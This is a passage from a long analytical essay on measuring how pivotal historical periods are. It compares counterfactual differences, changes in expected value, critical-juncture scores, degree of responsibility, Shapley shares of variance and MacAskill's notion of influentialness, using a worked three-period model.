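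Period 2 is harder, because a bad settlement would have left the outcome to chance. Suppose a draw from ten numbered balls decides period 3. After a good settlement, balls 1 to 9 bring success, and after a bad one only balls 1 to 3 do. The civilisation succeeded after a good settlement, so its ball was one of the first nine. With the same ball, it would have succeeded after a bad settlement in three of those nine cases. V would then have averaged about 33, so the good settlement made a difference of about 67. If a bad settlement would instead have led to a fresh draw, the chance of success would have been three in ten, V would have averaged 30, and the difference is 70.

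A probability tree doesn't determine whether 67 or 70 is correct, because it contains only the odds after each settlement, not what would have happened to this particular civilisation. The shared draw gives more sensible answers on other paths. If a civilisation succeeds after a bad settlement, its ball was 1, 2 or 3, so it would also have succeeded after a good one, and the settlement made no difference. With a fresh draw, the difference is 100 − 90 = +10, as if the bad settlement had helped. Over all the histories that follow a good settlement, though, both methods average 60, the gap between the expectations of 90 and 30.

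| Period | What happened | Counterfactual difference | Change in current expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Survival | +100 | +12 |
| 2 | Good settlement | +67 | +30 |
| 3 | Success | +100 | +10 |
| Total | | 267 | 52 |

The differences add up to 267, although the whole outcome is worth only 100. A defender of the view can reply that the differences aren't meant to be shares of the outcome. "What would we have lost without period 1?" and "What would we have lost without period 3?" are separate questions, and their answers don't have to add up to 100. This reply is fair when the subject is one period, but it helps less when someone wants to know which period was the hinge. In a history of a hundred periods, any of which could have ended in extinction, survival makes a difference of 100 in every period.

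The changes in the current expectation add up to the final value minus the initial expectation, which here is 100 − 48 = 52. The other 48 isn't credited to any period, because the civilisation could already expect it at the start.

The two columns also rank the periods differently. The settlement comes last by counterfactual difference but first by change in expectation. Survival had a probability of 80 per cent, and success had a probability of 90 per cent by the time period 3 began. Because both were likely, they changed the expectation only a little, even though much depended on them.

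### Probability jump and temporal leverage

Political scientists face the same problem when they study institutions. Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect some later outcome. They propose two measures of how critical a juncture is. The *probability jump* is the rise in the probability of the outcome from its lowest point just before or during the juncture to its level afterwards. It counts for more if the outcome ends up nearly certain. *Temporal leverage* compares how long the effects last with how long the juncture lasted. It is unrelated to MacAskill's use of "leverage", which concerns the effect of extra effort. January 1933 rates highly on both measures, since one month led to a regime of twelve years and made Nazi rule far more probable.

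They combine the measures in one formula:

Criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀).

P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities before and after, T₀ is the length of the juncture, T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome, and ln is the natural logarithm. A decision that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.6 scores 0.33 on the first factor, while a last-minute decision that raises it from 0.9 to 0.95 scores 0.05. The early decision can therefore be more critical even though the late one is closer to the result. Taking the logarithm of time keeps very old events from scoring highest on age alone. Capoccia and Kelemen offer the formula to make explicit what historians already argue about, and don't recommend that historians calculate such scores.

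When an outcome either happens or doesn't, the rise in its probability is proportional to the change in current expectation. On the fortunate path the rises are 0.12, 0.30 and 0.10. Dividing them by 1 − ln P₁ gives 0.08, 0.27 and 0.10. Period 3 now ranks ahead of period 1 because it left success certain, but the scores no longer add up to the total gain.

The model's periods have no stated length, so it has no equivalent of temporal leverage. A month has more temporal leverage than a decade with the same consequences. The measure is useful for finding moments when a few decisions mattered, but lower temporal leverage would be a poor reason to call a century less pivotal than a year.

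### What to compare a century with

Saying that the 20th century made a difference requires comparing it with another way the century could have gone. A general's victory can be compared with defeat, but the 20th century cannot be compared with its absence, because the 19th century could not have been followed directly by the 21st. The real century saved the future if the alternative is one that ended in nuclear war, but endangered it if the alternative is one in which nobody invented nuclear weapons.

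Careless comparisons can make any period look pivotal. If a large asteroid had wiped out humanity in 1847, everything since then would have been lost. Compared with that outcome, 1847 made an enormous difference because no such asteroid struck.

Historians who use counterfactuals try to prevent this with what Capoccia and Kelemen call the "minimal-rewrite rule". An acceptable alternative changes as little as possible, for instance by supposing that the people in charge took an option they had seriously considered and narrowly rejected. That excludes the asteroid and, if Turner is right, a return to full German democracy in January 1933. The rule also excludes alternatives whose supposed effects lie so far in the future that nobody could plausibly hold everything else equal. This second exclusion is awkward for claims about the hinge of history, since the effects they concern may lie millions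 of years away.

García-Montoya and Mahoney (2019), in *The Logic of Critical Event Analysis*, add a requirement of surprise. They say a critical event must be an important cause and also contingent, meaning that people had no good reason to expect it. They measure contingency by the proportion of possible cases in which the event doesn't happen. On that measure, surviving the hazard in the model has a contingency of 20 per cent, and a year without a catastrophic asteroid has a contingency of one in a hundred million at the rate MacAskill gives. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, makes a related change to the formal theory of causation by accounting for what is normal or typical, which is known to affect what people call a cause.

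These repairs require probabilities, which a counterfactual difference seemed not to need. The change in current expectation uses probabilities from the start. The expectation before a period averages over all the ways the period could go, so there is no need to choose a single alternative, but someone still has to assign a probability to each possibility.

A sensible contrast is most useful for near misses. Many scholars define a critical juncture as a time of change. Capoccia and Kelemen consider this a mistake, because a crisis may end with the old order restored even though real alternatives came close to winning. Studying only the crises that ended in change would bias any conclusion about what causes change. In earlier work on interwar Europe, Capoccia therefore compared democracies that collapsed with others that survived similar crises. A century that narrowly avoided a nuclear war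 could count as pivotal for the same reason, even if life afterwards went on much as before.

### Backup causes

Capoccia and Kelemen's other case is the growth of European Union law. In 1963 and 1964 the European Court of Justice ruled that individuals could rely on European law in their national courts, and that it overrode conflicting national law. The later legal system depended on both doctrines. But the court had a standing interest in extending European law and a steady supply of cases, so if it hadn't established the doctrines then, it "might well have done so later". Capoccia and Kelemen give more weight to Article 177 of the 1958 Treaty of Rome, which allows national courts to refer questions to the European court. The article was a chance addition suggested by a low-level German customs official, and the treaty could easily have gone without it.

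The court's later opportunities were backup causes, events that would have produced the same result if the actual cause had failed. A doctrine might be badly needed even if the particular years in which it appeared were not necessary to produce it.

Backups can reduce the difference made by *every* period to zero. Suppose each of two periods has a probability of one half of producing a good settlement, and V is 100 if at least one does and 0 otherwise. If both do, V would still have been 100 without either one alone. Neither period made a difference, even though V would have been 0 if both had failed to produce a good settlement.

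*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) deals with this by measuring how close an event came to being critical, meaning that the outcome depended on it. The event's *degree of responsibility* is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change to make it critical. An event that wasn't a cause at all has a degree of 0. In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one winning vote became critical, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes is critical and has a degree of 1. In the example of the two settlements, one change is enough, so each has a degree of 1/2.

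Chockler and Halpern borrow an example from the philosophical literature in which the backup never comes into play. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's shatters it a moment before Billy's would have. Suzy's throw made no difference to whether the bottle shattered, but it was obviously the cause. Billy's throw was not a cause, and his degree of responsibility is 0 in a model that represents which rock hit the bottle. Suzy's degree is 1 if the model allows a situation in which Billy throws with perfect accuracy and still misses, and 1/2 if that situation is excluded as unreasonable.

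People's judgements give the idea some support. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research on how people explain events, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which participants judged the responsibility of individuals in a group playing a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted the judgements better than either a simple counterfactual test or a measure based on how far each player's count was from the right answer.

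Degree of responsibility has two weaknesses as a measure of pivotal periods. First, the degrees don't add up to 1. They total 11/6 in the unanimous election and 6 in the close one, so there is still overcounting, which is usually fixed by using the Shapley share. Second, the measure counts backups regardless of how reliable they were. In the two-settlements example, each settlement has a degree of 1/2 whether the second was almost certain to come or came by a fluke.

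The change in expectation does depend on how reliable the later settlement is. With a probability of one half in each period, the expectation starts at 75. A good settlement in the first period raises it to 100, a gain of 25, and one in the second period then adds nothing. If the second settlement had been 99 per cent likely, the first would have added only 0.5, and if the second had been 1 per cent likely, the first would have added 49.5. But the first settlement gets credit for the whole gain merely because it came first.

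### Hindsight and foresight

People can calculate a counterfactual difference only after they know how V turned out, which nobody will for a very long time. Someone who says that *this* century is the hinge must therefore mean something that can be true before then. The obvious candidate is the century's *stakes*, the gap in expected V between the two ways the century can go. In the model, the stakes are 60 in period 1 and, for a civilisation that reaches them, 60 in period 2 and 100 in period 3.

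A hindsight measure can also give great importance to trivial acts. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, imagines helping someone across a road. The brief delay changes who is later born, and a century later one resulting chain of events ends in permanent totalitarian rule. Judged by its results, the kindness was one of the worst events in history. Greaves thinks it a little strange to call the act a catastrophe but doesn't find the verdict clearly wrong. The verdict wouldn't justify any effort to prevent such acts, since not helping was just as likely to end in disaster. One could avoid it by counting only effects that someone could reasonably have predicted, but she suggests that it may then be more natural to define a catastrophe by expected value from the outset.

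*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) defines an existential catastrophe as an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Its main example is a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves only a slight chance of escape. If humanity later loses that chance, it has suffered two catastrophes, one when the regime took over and another when escape became impossible. A definition that required a permanent loss would be hard to apply to the takeover, because nobody could tell whether the loss was permanent while escape remained possible.

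In the model, the hazard destroys all of the initial 48. A bad settlement destroys 30 of the 60 that the survivors had, and a failure in period 3 then destroys the remaining 30. Whether the bad settlement is a catastrophe in its own right depends on what counts as a large fraction. Greaves suggests that either 90 per cent or 50 per cent would be reasonable, and this settlement destroys exactly 50 per cent.

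Some civilisations succeed despite a bad settlement. In hindsight, the settlement made no difference to them, at least if the draw in period 3 would have been the same either way. At the time, however, the settlement lowered their expected value by 30, and period 3 then raised it by 70. Cotton-Barratt and Ord similarly describe an escape from the totalitarian regime as a catastrophe balanced by a later gain in expected value. They call an event that greatly raises expected value an existential *eucatastrophe*, and give the origin of life as a probable example.

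The difference between the two ways of judging came up in an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. Asked for a past catastrophe of this kind, one commenter named the prehistoric eruption of the Toba volcano, which he said only about a thousand breeding pairs of humans survived. Another doubted, given the state of the present world, that most of the expected value had been lost. Both could be right. If the eruption really brought humanity so close to extinction, the expected value fell steeply at the time and rose again as people recovered, and we can infer little about the size of the fall from their survival.

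We should therefore judge Toba by the probabilities that held just before and just after the eruption, but it is less clear whose probabilities to use. Mogensen raises this question about past eras in general, since people at the time were ignorant of much that we know. It also arises for Chockler and Halpern's *degree of blame*, which is the degree of responsibility that someone should have expected an act to have before performing it. If ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which, that one has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. The expectation may rest on what a person believed, should have believed, or came to believe afterwards, and Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have used all three. Nobody before Toba had beliefs about the long-run future that could usefully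 supply such an expectation. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that they mean objective probabilities, which would settle whose probabilities to use if historical events have objective probabilities.

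## The view that credit should be divided among interdependent periods

Because each counterfactual difference is calculated by removing one period and leaving the others in place, the differences can add up to far more than the outcome, or to zero. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, divides the outcome among the periods so that their shares always add up to the whole. On this view, a period is pivotal if its share is large.

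### How the Shapley value works

Sempere's *Shapley values* illustrates the method with two donors, Alice and Bob, who have $1,000 each. Together they fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of good. If either had held back, the project would have failed, so each made a counterfactual difference of 15. The two differences add up to 30, twice what the project achieved.

To find the Shapley values, suppose the donors arrive one at a time. If Alice arrives first, her $1,000 adds nothing by itself, and Bob's then completes the project and adds 15. If Bob arrives first, Alice adds the 15. Each donor adds 0 in one order and 15 in the other, so each has a Shapley value of 7.5.

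Double counting can also lead to bad decisions. Suppose Alice and Bob could instead fund separate $1,000 projects worth 10 units each. If each wants to make the largest counterfactual difference, both will choose the joint project, because each counts all 15 of its units, and together they will achieve 15 units instead of 20. If they compare Shapley values, they will choose the separate projects, because each gets credit for 10 units rather than 7.5.

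Sempere's example of the opposite error is the invention of calculus. If Newton had never lived, Leibniz would still have invented it, and vice versa, so neither made a counterfactual difference. But whoever comes first in an ordering adds all the value and the other adds none, so averaging over the two orderings gives each half the credit. In the earlier example of two good settlements, either of which would have been enough, each likewise gets 50.

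For any number of contributors n, let v(S) be what a group S achieves. The Shapley value of contributor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ].

The sum covers every group S that leaves out i, |S| is the number of members in S, and k! is the number of ways to order k things. The first bracket is the proportion of all orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. With three contributors, a given contributor comes first in one-third of the orders, last in one-third, second after one of the others in one-sixth, and second after the other in one-sixth.

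Shapley proved that only this rule satisfies four conditions, which Sempere lists in *Shapley Values II* (2020). *Efficiency* means that the shares add up to what everyone achieves together. *Symmetry* means that two contributors who would add the same amount to every group get the same share. *Null player* means that a contributor who adds nothing to any group gets nothing. *Linearity* means that if we treat two independent games as one, each contributor's share is the sum of their shares in the two.

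Linearity and indifference to who comes first are different conditions, though Sempere's first post conflated them. Suppose we add contributors in a single fixed order, such as chronological order, and credit each with what it adds. This rule satisfies efficiency, linearity and the null player condition, and violates only symmetry.

Linearity may seem an odd condition to impose on a variance, because the variances of two related quantities don't generally add. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) uses an alternative result that Young proved in 1985. It replaces linearity with the condition that a contributor's share depends only on what that contributor adds to each group, and never falls when those amounts rise. Crediting contributors in order of time satisfies this condition too. The choice between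 the two rules therefore depends on symmetry, the condition that contributors who add the same amounts get the same share, even when one acts long after the other.

### Dividing the variance

To apply the Shapley value to history, we have to say what a group of periods achieves. We can ask how much someone would know about V after learning how those periods went, since we can't remove a century and see what happens. The *explained variance* of a group of periods is the variance of the expectation of V given what happened in them. It is zero for the empty group and 2,496 for all three periods of the model.

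Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021) use this idea in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* to separate what a cause adds from what it inherits. Suppose train A is late, train B waits for it, and train C waits for B. B's *intrinsic contribution* to C's delay is only the delay that B adds to the one it inherited from A. Similarly, each period inherits a situation and adds chance events of its own. In the model, these are whether the hazard strikes, which settlement the civilisation reaches if it survives, and which of the ten balls it draws in period 3. Period 3 inherits the odds of 0.9 or 0.3 from the settlement, so they aren't part of its intrinsic contribution.

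Janzing and colleagues contrast this with influence in the sense of what someone could have changed. Suppose three authors write a document in turn, each contributing one section. The last could also have rewritten the other two sections, and so had the most influence in this sense. Their other example is the driver of a bank's money van, who could have stolen the money. The driver would not belong in an account of what affects the bank's revenue unless there was a significant probability of theft. By the same reasoning, a decade in which some ruler could have destroyed civilisation, but almost certainly wouldn't, contributes little to the variance of V.

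Statisticians arrived at the same division while studying which uncertain inputs to a computer model account for most of the spread in its output. Art Owen connected the problem to the Shapley value in 2014. *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024) explains that the resulting *Shapley effects* divide the joint contribution of several inputs among those inputs and are never negative. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) compares them with Sobol' indices, an older measure that reports separate and joint effects without dividing the joint ones. Shapley effects can take a lot of computing, because each new input doubles the number of groups of inputs. The three-period model has eight groups of periods, counting the empty one, but a history of a hundred centuries has about 10³⁰.

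The calculation below assumes the shared draw from the previous section, where balls 1 to 9 bring success after a good settlement and balls 1 to 3 bring success after a bad one.

| What someone learns | Possible expectations of V | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Period 1 | 0 or 60 | 576 |
| Period 2 | 24 or 72 | 576 |
| Period 3 | 80 (balls 1–3), 40 (balls 4–9) or 0 (ball 10) | 576 |
| Periods 1 and 2 | 0, 30 or 90 | 1,296 |
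| Periods 1 and 3 | 0, 50 or 100 | 1,296 |
| Periods 2 and 3 | 0 or 80 | 1,536 |
| All three | 0 or 100 | 2,496 |

Someone who learns only that the settlement would be good expects 0.8 × 90 = 72, because the hazard may still strike. Someone who learns only that it would be bad expects 24. Both figures differ from 48 by 24, so the settlement explains 24² = 576 of the variance on its own. The other two periods also explain 576 on their own, by coincidence.

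The amount that each period adds depends on which periods come before it in the count:

| Order of counting | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 576 | 720 | 1,200 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 576 | 1,200 | 720 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 720 | 576 | 1,200 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 960 | 576 | 960 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 720 | 1,200 | 576 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 960 | 960 | 576 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 752 | 872 | 872 |

The first row takes the periods in chronological order, and its entries are the resolved variances. The last row shows the Shapley shares, which are 30, 35 and 35 per cent of the total, compared with 23, 29 and 48 per cent in chronological order. Period 3 no longer stands out, because it ties with the settlement and neither is far ahead of the hazard.

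### Joint effects

Each of the three periods explains 576 on its own, for a total of 1,728. The other 768 comes from *joint effects*, which arise because the importance of one period's result depends on the results of others.

Periods 1 and 2 are interdependent. The initial expectation is 48. Learning only of survival raises it by 12, and learning only of a good settlement raises it by 24. If these effects added up, someone who learned both would expect 48 + 12 + 24 = 84. The correct figure is 90, because a good settlement is worth more once survival is certain. If the hazard strikes, it makes no difference which settlement would have followed. Across the possible outcomes, the average squared gap between the additive figure and the correct expectation is 144.

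| Periods involved | Joint effect |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 144 |
| 1 and 3 | 144 |
| 2 and 3 | 384 |
| All three | 96 |

Shapley shares divide each joint effect equally among the periods involved. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (Saha, Rathore and colleagues, 2025) proves this rule for any set of independent inputs. Period 1 therefore gets 576 + 72 + 72 + 32 = 752. Counting in order of time instead credits each joint effect entirely to the last period involved. Period 1 then gets none of the joint effects, period 2 gets 144, and period 3 gets 144 + 384 + 96 = 624. Since all three periods explain the same amount on their own, all of period 3's lead in resolved variance comes from crediting joint effects to the last period.

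Dividing the joint effects also changes how much credit period 1 gets in the earlier example, where it led either to a certain 50 or to a gamble on 0 or 100. Period 1 previously got none of the variance but two-thirds of the entropy reduction. Learning only how the gamble would turn out moves the expectation from 50 to 25 or 75, which explains 625 of the total variance of 1,250. The remaining 625 is a joint effect, and period 1's Shapley share is half of it, 312.5, or 25 per cent of the total. This seems a reasonable compromise, because without period 1 we wouldn't know whether the gamble mattered.

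In the bet on two heads in a row, where the second toss settled twice as much as the first, each toss has a Shapley share of 3/32.

### Results that depend on what nobody can observe

The tie between periods 2 and 3 depends on the shared draw. Suppose instead that each settlement has its own urn, with the same odds as before, and that the civilisation draws one ball from each but uses only the ball from its own settlement's urn. The tree is unchanged, so nobody could tell which version was correct from records of what happened to a million such civilisations.

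The Shapley shares still change. With separate draws, a civilisation can be lucky in one urn and unlucky in the other, so learning the draws without knowing the settlement is less informative. Period 3 alone now explains 480 instead of 576, and periods 1 and 3 together explain 1,176 instead of 1,296.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley share, shared draw | 752 | 872 | 872 |
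| Shapley share, separate draws | 748 | 928 | 820 |
| In order of time, either version | 576 | 720 | 1,200 |

With separate draws, the settlement becomes the hinge. The time-ordered figures stay the same because they depend only on the variance explained by period 1, by periods 1 and 2, and by all three, which the tree determines. Saha and colleagues show more generally that observed data are enough to calculate contributions in causal order if there are no hidden common causes. They found no general way to calculate the Shapley version without knowing, or making assumptions about, the mechanism that produced the data.

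Janzing and colleagues acknowledge the problem and give a starker example. X and Y are binary variables, and in the data Y looks like a fair coin toss unrelated to X. Y may have nothing to do with X, or a hidden fair coin toss may determine whether Y equals X or its opposite. The data are identical in both cases, but X contributes nothing to Y in the first and half a bit in the second.

They argue that this dependence may be a virtue. Suppose X is a message and Y is the same message encrypted with a random secret key. Nobody can detect any relation between the two without the key, yet the message plainly contributed to the encrypted text. This defence works well for encryption because the key exists and someone could find it. It is weaker for the hidden draw in the model. If a civilisation never reached a settlement, the draw that would have followed never took place, and there may be no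 fact about which ball it would have drawn.

The same difficulty appears when we divide credit along a single history. On the fortunate path, V ends 52 above its initial expectation. We now define v(S) as the expected value of V given the actual results of the periods in S, and average over the six orders as before. With the shared draw, the shares of the 52 depend on which ball came up.

| Ball drawn | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
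|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | 17 | 13 | 22 |
| 4 to 9 | 15⅓ | 36⅓ | ⅓ |

These shares avoid the overcounting that comes with counterfactual differences, which added up to 267 on this path. They also make sense if we can see the ball. Ball 2 would have brought success after either settlement, so luck in period 3 deserves more of the credit. With ball 5, success required a good settlement, so the settlement gets most of the credit. But a historian who knows only that the civilisation survived, settled well and succeeded can't tell which row applies.

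Two recent papers on sequences of decisions deal with this by making different assumptions. Triantafyllou and colleagues assume "noise monotonicity", roughly that a luckier draw never leads to a worse result, whatever came before. The shared draw satisfies this, since a lower-numbered ball is at least as good as a higher-numbered one after either settlement. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, assume that what would follow one choice is independent of what would follow another, as with separate draws. Both papers point out that their assumption places no restriction on the observable probabilities. Each assumption is therefore harmless for many purposes, but evidence can't show which one is right. In the three-period model, whether the settlement is the hinge or only ties with period 3 depends on which assumption is used.

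### Where one period ends and the next begins

If a historian treats periods 2 and 3 as a single period, the merged period explains 1,536 alone and adds 1,920 after period 1. Its Shapley share is the average of these, 1,728. With the shared draw, the two periods had 872 each when counted separately, or 1,744 together. The totals differ by 16 because the joint effect of all three periods, 96, is split equally among the contributors. Periods 2 and 3 get two-thirds of it, or 64, when counted separately, but the merged period gets only half, or 48.

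Janzing and colleagues describe the same effect in general terms. The Shapley value averages over every combination of background conditions, and merging two steps removes some of those combinations. Adding a step that involves no chance has no effect.

Sempere would like a rule for dividing credit to have what he calls "irrelevance of cabals", which means that a group of contributors gets the same total whether it counts as one contributor or several. He says that the Shapley value lacks this property because contributors gain by splitting up, but splitting up can also lower their total, as the hiring example in his first post shows. An organisation has one job, worth 100 units if someone fills it, and three equally good applicants. The Shapley value gives the organisation 75 and the applicants about 8.3 each, or 25 altogether. If the applicants counted as one contributor, the organisation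 couldn't fill the job without them, and they would get 50.

For variance, however, Sempere is right that splitting a period never reduces its total share, so long as each period's chance events are independent of the others', because joint effects are then never negative. The increase can be large. In the game where eleven players need an odd number of 1s, the entire variance is one joint effect, so each player has a share of one-eleventh, and the first ten together have ten-elevenths. If we count the first ten moves as a single era, that era's share is only half, and the last player's share rises from one-eleventh to half.

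This is a serious problem for claims about the hinge of history, because historians know much more about recent times and divide them more finely. A book with ten chapters on the 20th century and one on the whole of the Middle Ages would tend to raise the 20th century's total share, even if it contained no new facts about that century. Resolved variance doesn't have this problem, because a merged period's score is always the sum of its parts' scores.

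Sempere suggests fixing a standard list of contributors, perhaps by treating each moment of a person's conscious experience as a separate contributor. The natural equivalent for history would be periods of equal length. This would prevent anyone from choosing boundaries to favour a particular era, but the shares would still depend on whether history was divided into centuries or decades, and there is no obvious reason to prefer either.

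### Order of occurrence and order of importance

Defenders of time order can argue that periods of history don't need averaging over orders. Averaging is useful when several causes act side by side, because any single order of counting them is arbitrary, but periods can occur in only one order. Counting period 3 first means asking how much its draw would reveal to someone who didn't yet know whether the civilisation had survived, and nobody is ever in that position. Janzing and colleagues, who generally favour the Shapley version, accept that contributions in a single order seem reasonable when a process has time order as its only causal order.

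On the Shapley view, when a contribution happens doesn't determine how important it is. Sempere imagines that the Indian government builds an expensive vaccination system, and that a charity then persuades more people to use it by sending reminders. The extra vaccinations require both the system and the reminders, and still would if the charity had been ready first and the government had built the system later. Crediting only the later contributor would give all the credit to the charity in the first case and to the government in the second. In the model, the joint effect of 384 similarly depends on the settlement as much as on the draw, and period 3 gets all of it only because it comes later.

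Part of Sempere's argument doesn't apply to history. He worries that Alice will wait until Bob has donated and then claim all 15 units for herself, and the Shapley value removes her reason to wait. But periods of history can't choose when they occur, so there is no such incentive to remove. Without this argument, the case for symmetry rests on the intuition that equal contributions deserve equal credit. Saha and colleagues note that even this is controversial, since symmetrical methods can obscure known causal relationships. They consider the two versions suited to different purposes.

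Toby Ord raised a related objection in reply to Sempere's first post. If Bob has already paid his $1,000, Alice can produce 15 units by joining him or 10 by funding her own project. If she chose by Shapley value, she would fund her own project, and the world would be worse off. Ord suggested treating existing commitments as background and dividing credit only among decisions that are still open. Sempere answered that this would let people manipulate others by committing early, and that whether a past decision still counts as open depends on one's theory of rational choice.

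People in past centuries can't manipulate anyone, so Ord's proposal seems right for people assessing their own period. In the model, those who have survived the hazard would divide only the remaining variance of 2,400. With the shared draw, periods 2 and 3 would get 1,200 each, compared with 900 and 1,500 when credit is assigned in order of time.

Triantafyllou and colleagues use both rules in a single analysis. They simulate a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis over up to 20 rounds, and ask why a different treatment at some point would have changed the outcome. They divide the part of the effect that runs through the patient's condition by calculating variance contributions in order of time, because one condition follows another. They use Shapley values to divide the part that runs through later decisions, because the clinician and the assistant both act throughout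 and neither comes first. When they measure the two decision-makers' effects separately, the sum differs from the combined effect by up to 95 per cent, while the Shapley values always add up to it.

This division of labour suggests a similar one for history. Centuries follow one another, as the patient's conditions do, but states, churches and companies last through many periods and act alongside one another. There is therefore a better reason to average over orders when dividing credit for the outcome of the Cold War between the United States and the Soviet Union than when dividing it between the 1960s and the 1980s.

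In one simulated case of sepsis, the treatment failed, but a different choice at step 10 would have had an 82 per cent chance of success. Part of the effect of that choice runs through the patient's condition. Knowing what the condition would have been at step 13 removes almost all the uncertainty about this part of the effect, while knowing it at any earlier step removes much less. Across 437 changed treatments, a few steps usually accounted for most of this variance, however long the treatment continued. So a process can have a hinge even when every step affects the next. But the simulation measured the effects of particular changes in sepsis treatment, which are not much of a guide to how concentrated the variance of history is.

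Li and colleagues do use Shapley values for steps in time. They work on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and want to know which of its actions deserve credit for a reward. In one of their games, the first move leads to one of two branches. On the "skill" branch the last move decides whether the player wins, and on the "luck" branch a coin toss does. A player who moves at random has an even chance of winning on either branch, so the first move doesn't change the expected result and its resolved variance is zero. Li and colleagues think the first move should get more credit when it leads to the skill branch, and the last move should get none on the luck branch. Of the methods they tested, only theirs met both requirements.

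Their credits also depend on what they compare each action with. In another test, the software needs 13 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. When each step is compared with a random move, the credit is spread almost evenly, because every step has to be right, though it tapers off after the door opens. If the steps are instead compared with those of a program that always heads for the goal but ignores walls and can't use the key, the steps beyond the door get almost no credit, because that program would have taken them anyway. The rest is divided equally among picking up the key, unlocking the door and the steps in the first room that the program would have got wrong.

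In the three-period model, the probabilities on the tree are this standard of comparison. If the chance of surviving the hazard were 99 per cent instead of 80 per cent, period 1's Shapley share of the variance would fall from 30 per cent to about 2 per cent, although everything would still depend on survival.

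## The view that what matters is what effort can change

Leverage is the expected gain in V from one more unit of direct effort. It is defined from the perspective of someone living in a history who has money or time to give, whereas resolved variance, counterfactual differences and Shapley shares describe the history from the outside. On this view, a period that settles everything is unimportant if nobody living in it can affect how it goes.

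### MacAskill's two definitions

*Are we living at the most influential time in history?* defines one time as more influential than another if you would rather give an additional unit of resources to a longtermist altruist living at the first time than to one living at the second, on condition that the altruist spends it on direct work and doesn't invest it. No currency spans the whole of history, so MacAskill suggests a megajoule of stored energy as the unit, which is about the energy in a bowl of cooked rice. It could take the form of grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in the future.

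This definition only ranks times. In a 2022 book chapter, MacAskill turned it into a quantity, the *influentialness* of a time, which is how much expected good someone can do then by directly spending a unit of resources. With this measure, one century can be called ten times as influential as another. He adds that a time can be influential for some of the people alive in it and not for others. A farmer in the Central African Republic may live at a time with excellent opportunities to protect the long-run future but have access to none of them. For practical purposes, MacAskill therefore prefers to speak of person-times, meaning a particular person at a particular date.

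In 2019 MacAskill admitted to bundling two ideas, how pivotal a time is and how much people can do about it. *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to…* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020), an interview with the economist Philip Trammell, separates them. Its introduction argues that some future moment has a good chance of being "both more pivotal and more malleable than our own". A time needs both qualities to be influential in MacAskill's sense.

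### Spending now or investing

MacAskill chose his definition to help people decide whether to spend their money now or invest it for successors who share their aims. At a real return of 5 per cent a year, a fund grows 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the world economy grows one percentage point more slowly than the fund, the fund's share of the economy also grows sevenfold over that time. Trammell told Wiblin and colleagues that the US stock market had returned over 7 per cent a year for a century. At that rate, money doubles roughly every ten years and so grows about a thousandfold in a hundred. Any reason to spend today has to outweigh that growth.

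One such reason would be that the present is unusually influential. Suppose that each extra unit does as much good as the one before, and that the fund is at no risk. Spending today then beats waiting 200 years only if today is more than 17,000 times as influential as the later date.

The same arithmetic explains why the definition excludes investment. A coin invested in 1600 at 5 per cent a year would have grown to about a billion coins by now. If influentialness included such gains, earlier times would tend to count as more influential merely because their money had longer to grow. MacAskill therefore wants to compare a unit spent then with a unit spent now.

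Besides earning returns, waiting can let someone with better judgement or better options spend the money. MacAskill suggests regarding future people, "somewhat cold-heartedly", as machines that turn resources into good outcomes, and giving the resources to the best machine. Suppose the right use of your money is worth 1, any other use is worth nothing, and you have a 60 per cent chance of picking the right one. If a successor has an 80 per cent chance, passing the money on is worth 0.2 more than spending it yourself. Now suppose you would both choose correctly, but your options differ. Your best option is worth 1, and your successor's is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0.5. The successor's average is 1.25, so passing the money on is better. If the chance of the better option is only 10 per cent, the average falls to 0.65, and spending the money yourself is better.

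### Influentialness in Trammell's model

*Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020) treats the timing of giving as an economic problem. In MacAskill's summary of the basic model, the good a donor can expect to do at a given time depends on how much the donor spends, how quickly further spending becomes less useful, and influentialness, which is a scale factor for the opportunities available at that time.

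If the scale factor never changes, the best plan is to spend a fixed proportion of the fund each year. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, gives the formula:

Proportion spent each year = (rη − r + δ) / η.

Here r is the interest rate, δ is the rate at which the donor discounts the future, and η measures how quickly returns diminish. If η is 1, each doubling of spending adds the same amount of good. With r at 5 per cent, δ at 1 per cent and η at 1, the donor should spend 1 per cent of the fund a year. If η is 2, so returns diminish faster, the donor should spend 3 per cent a year.

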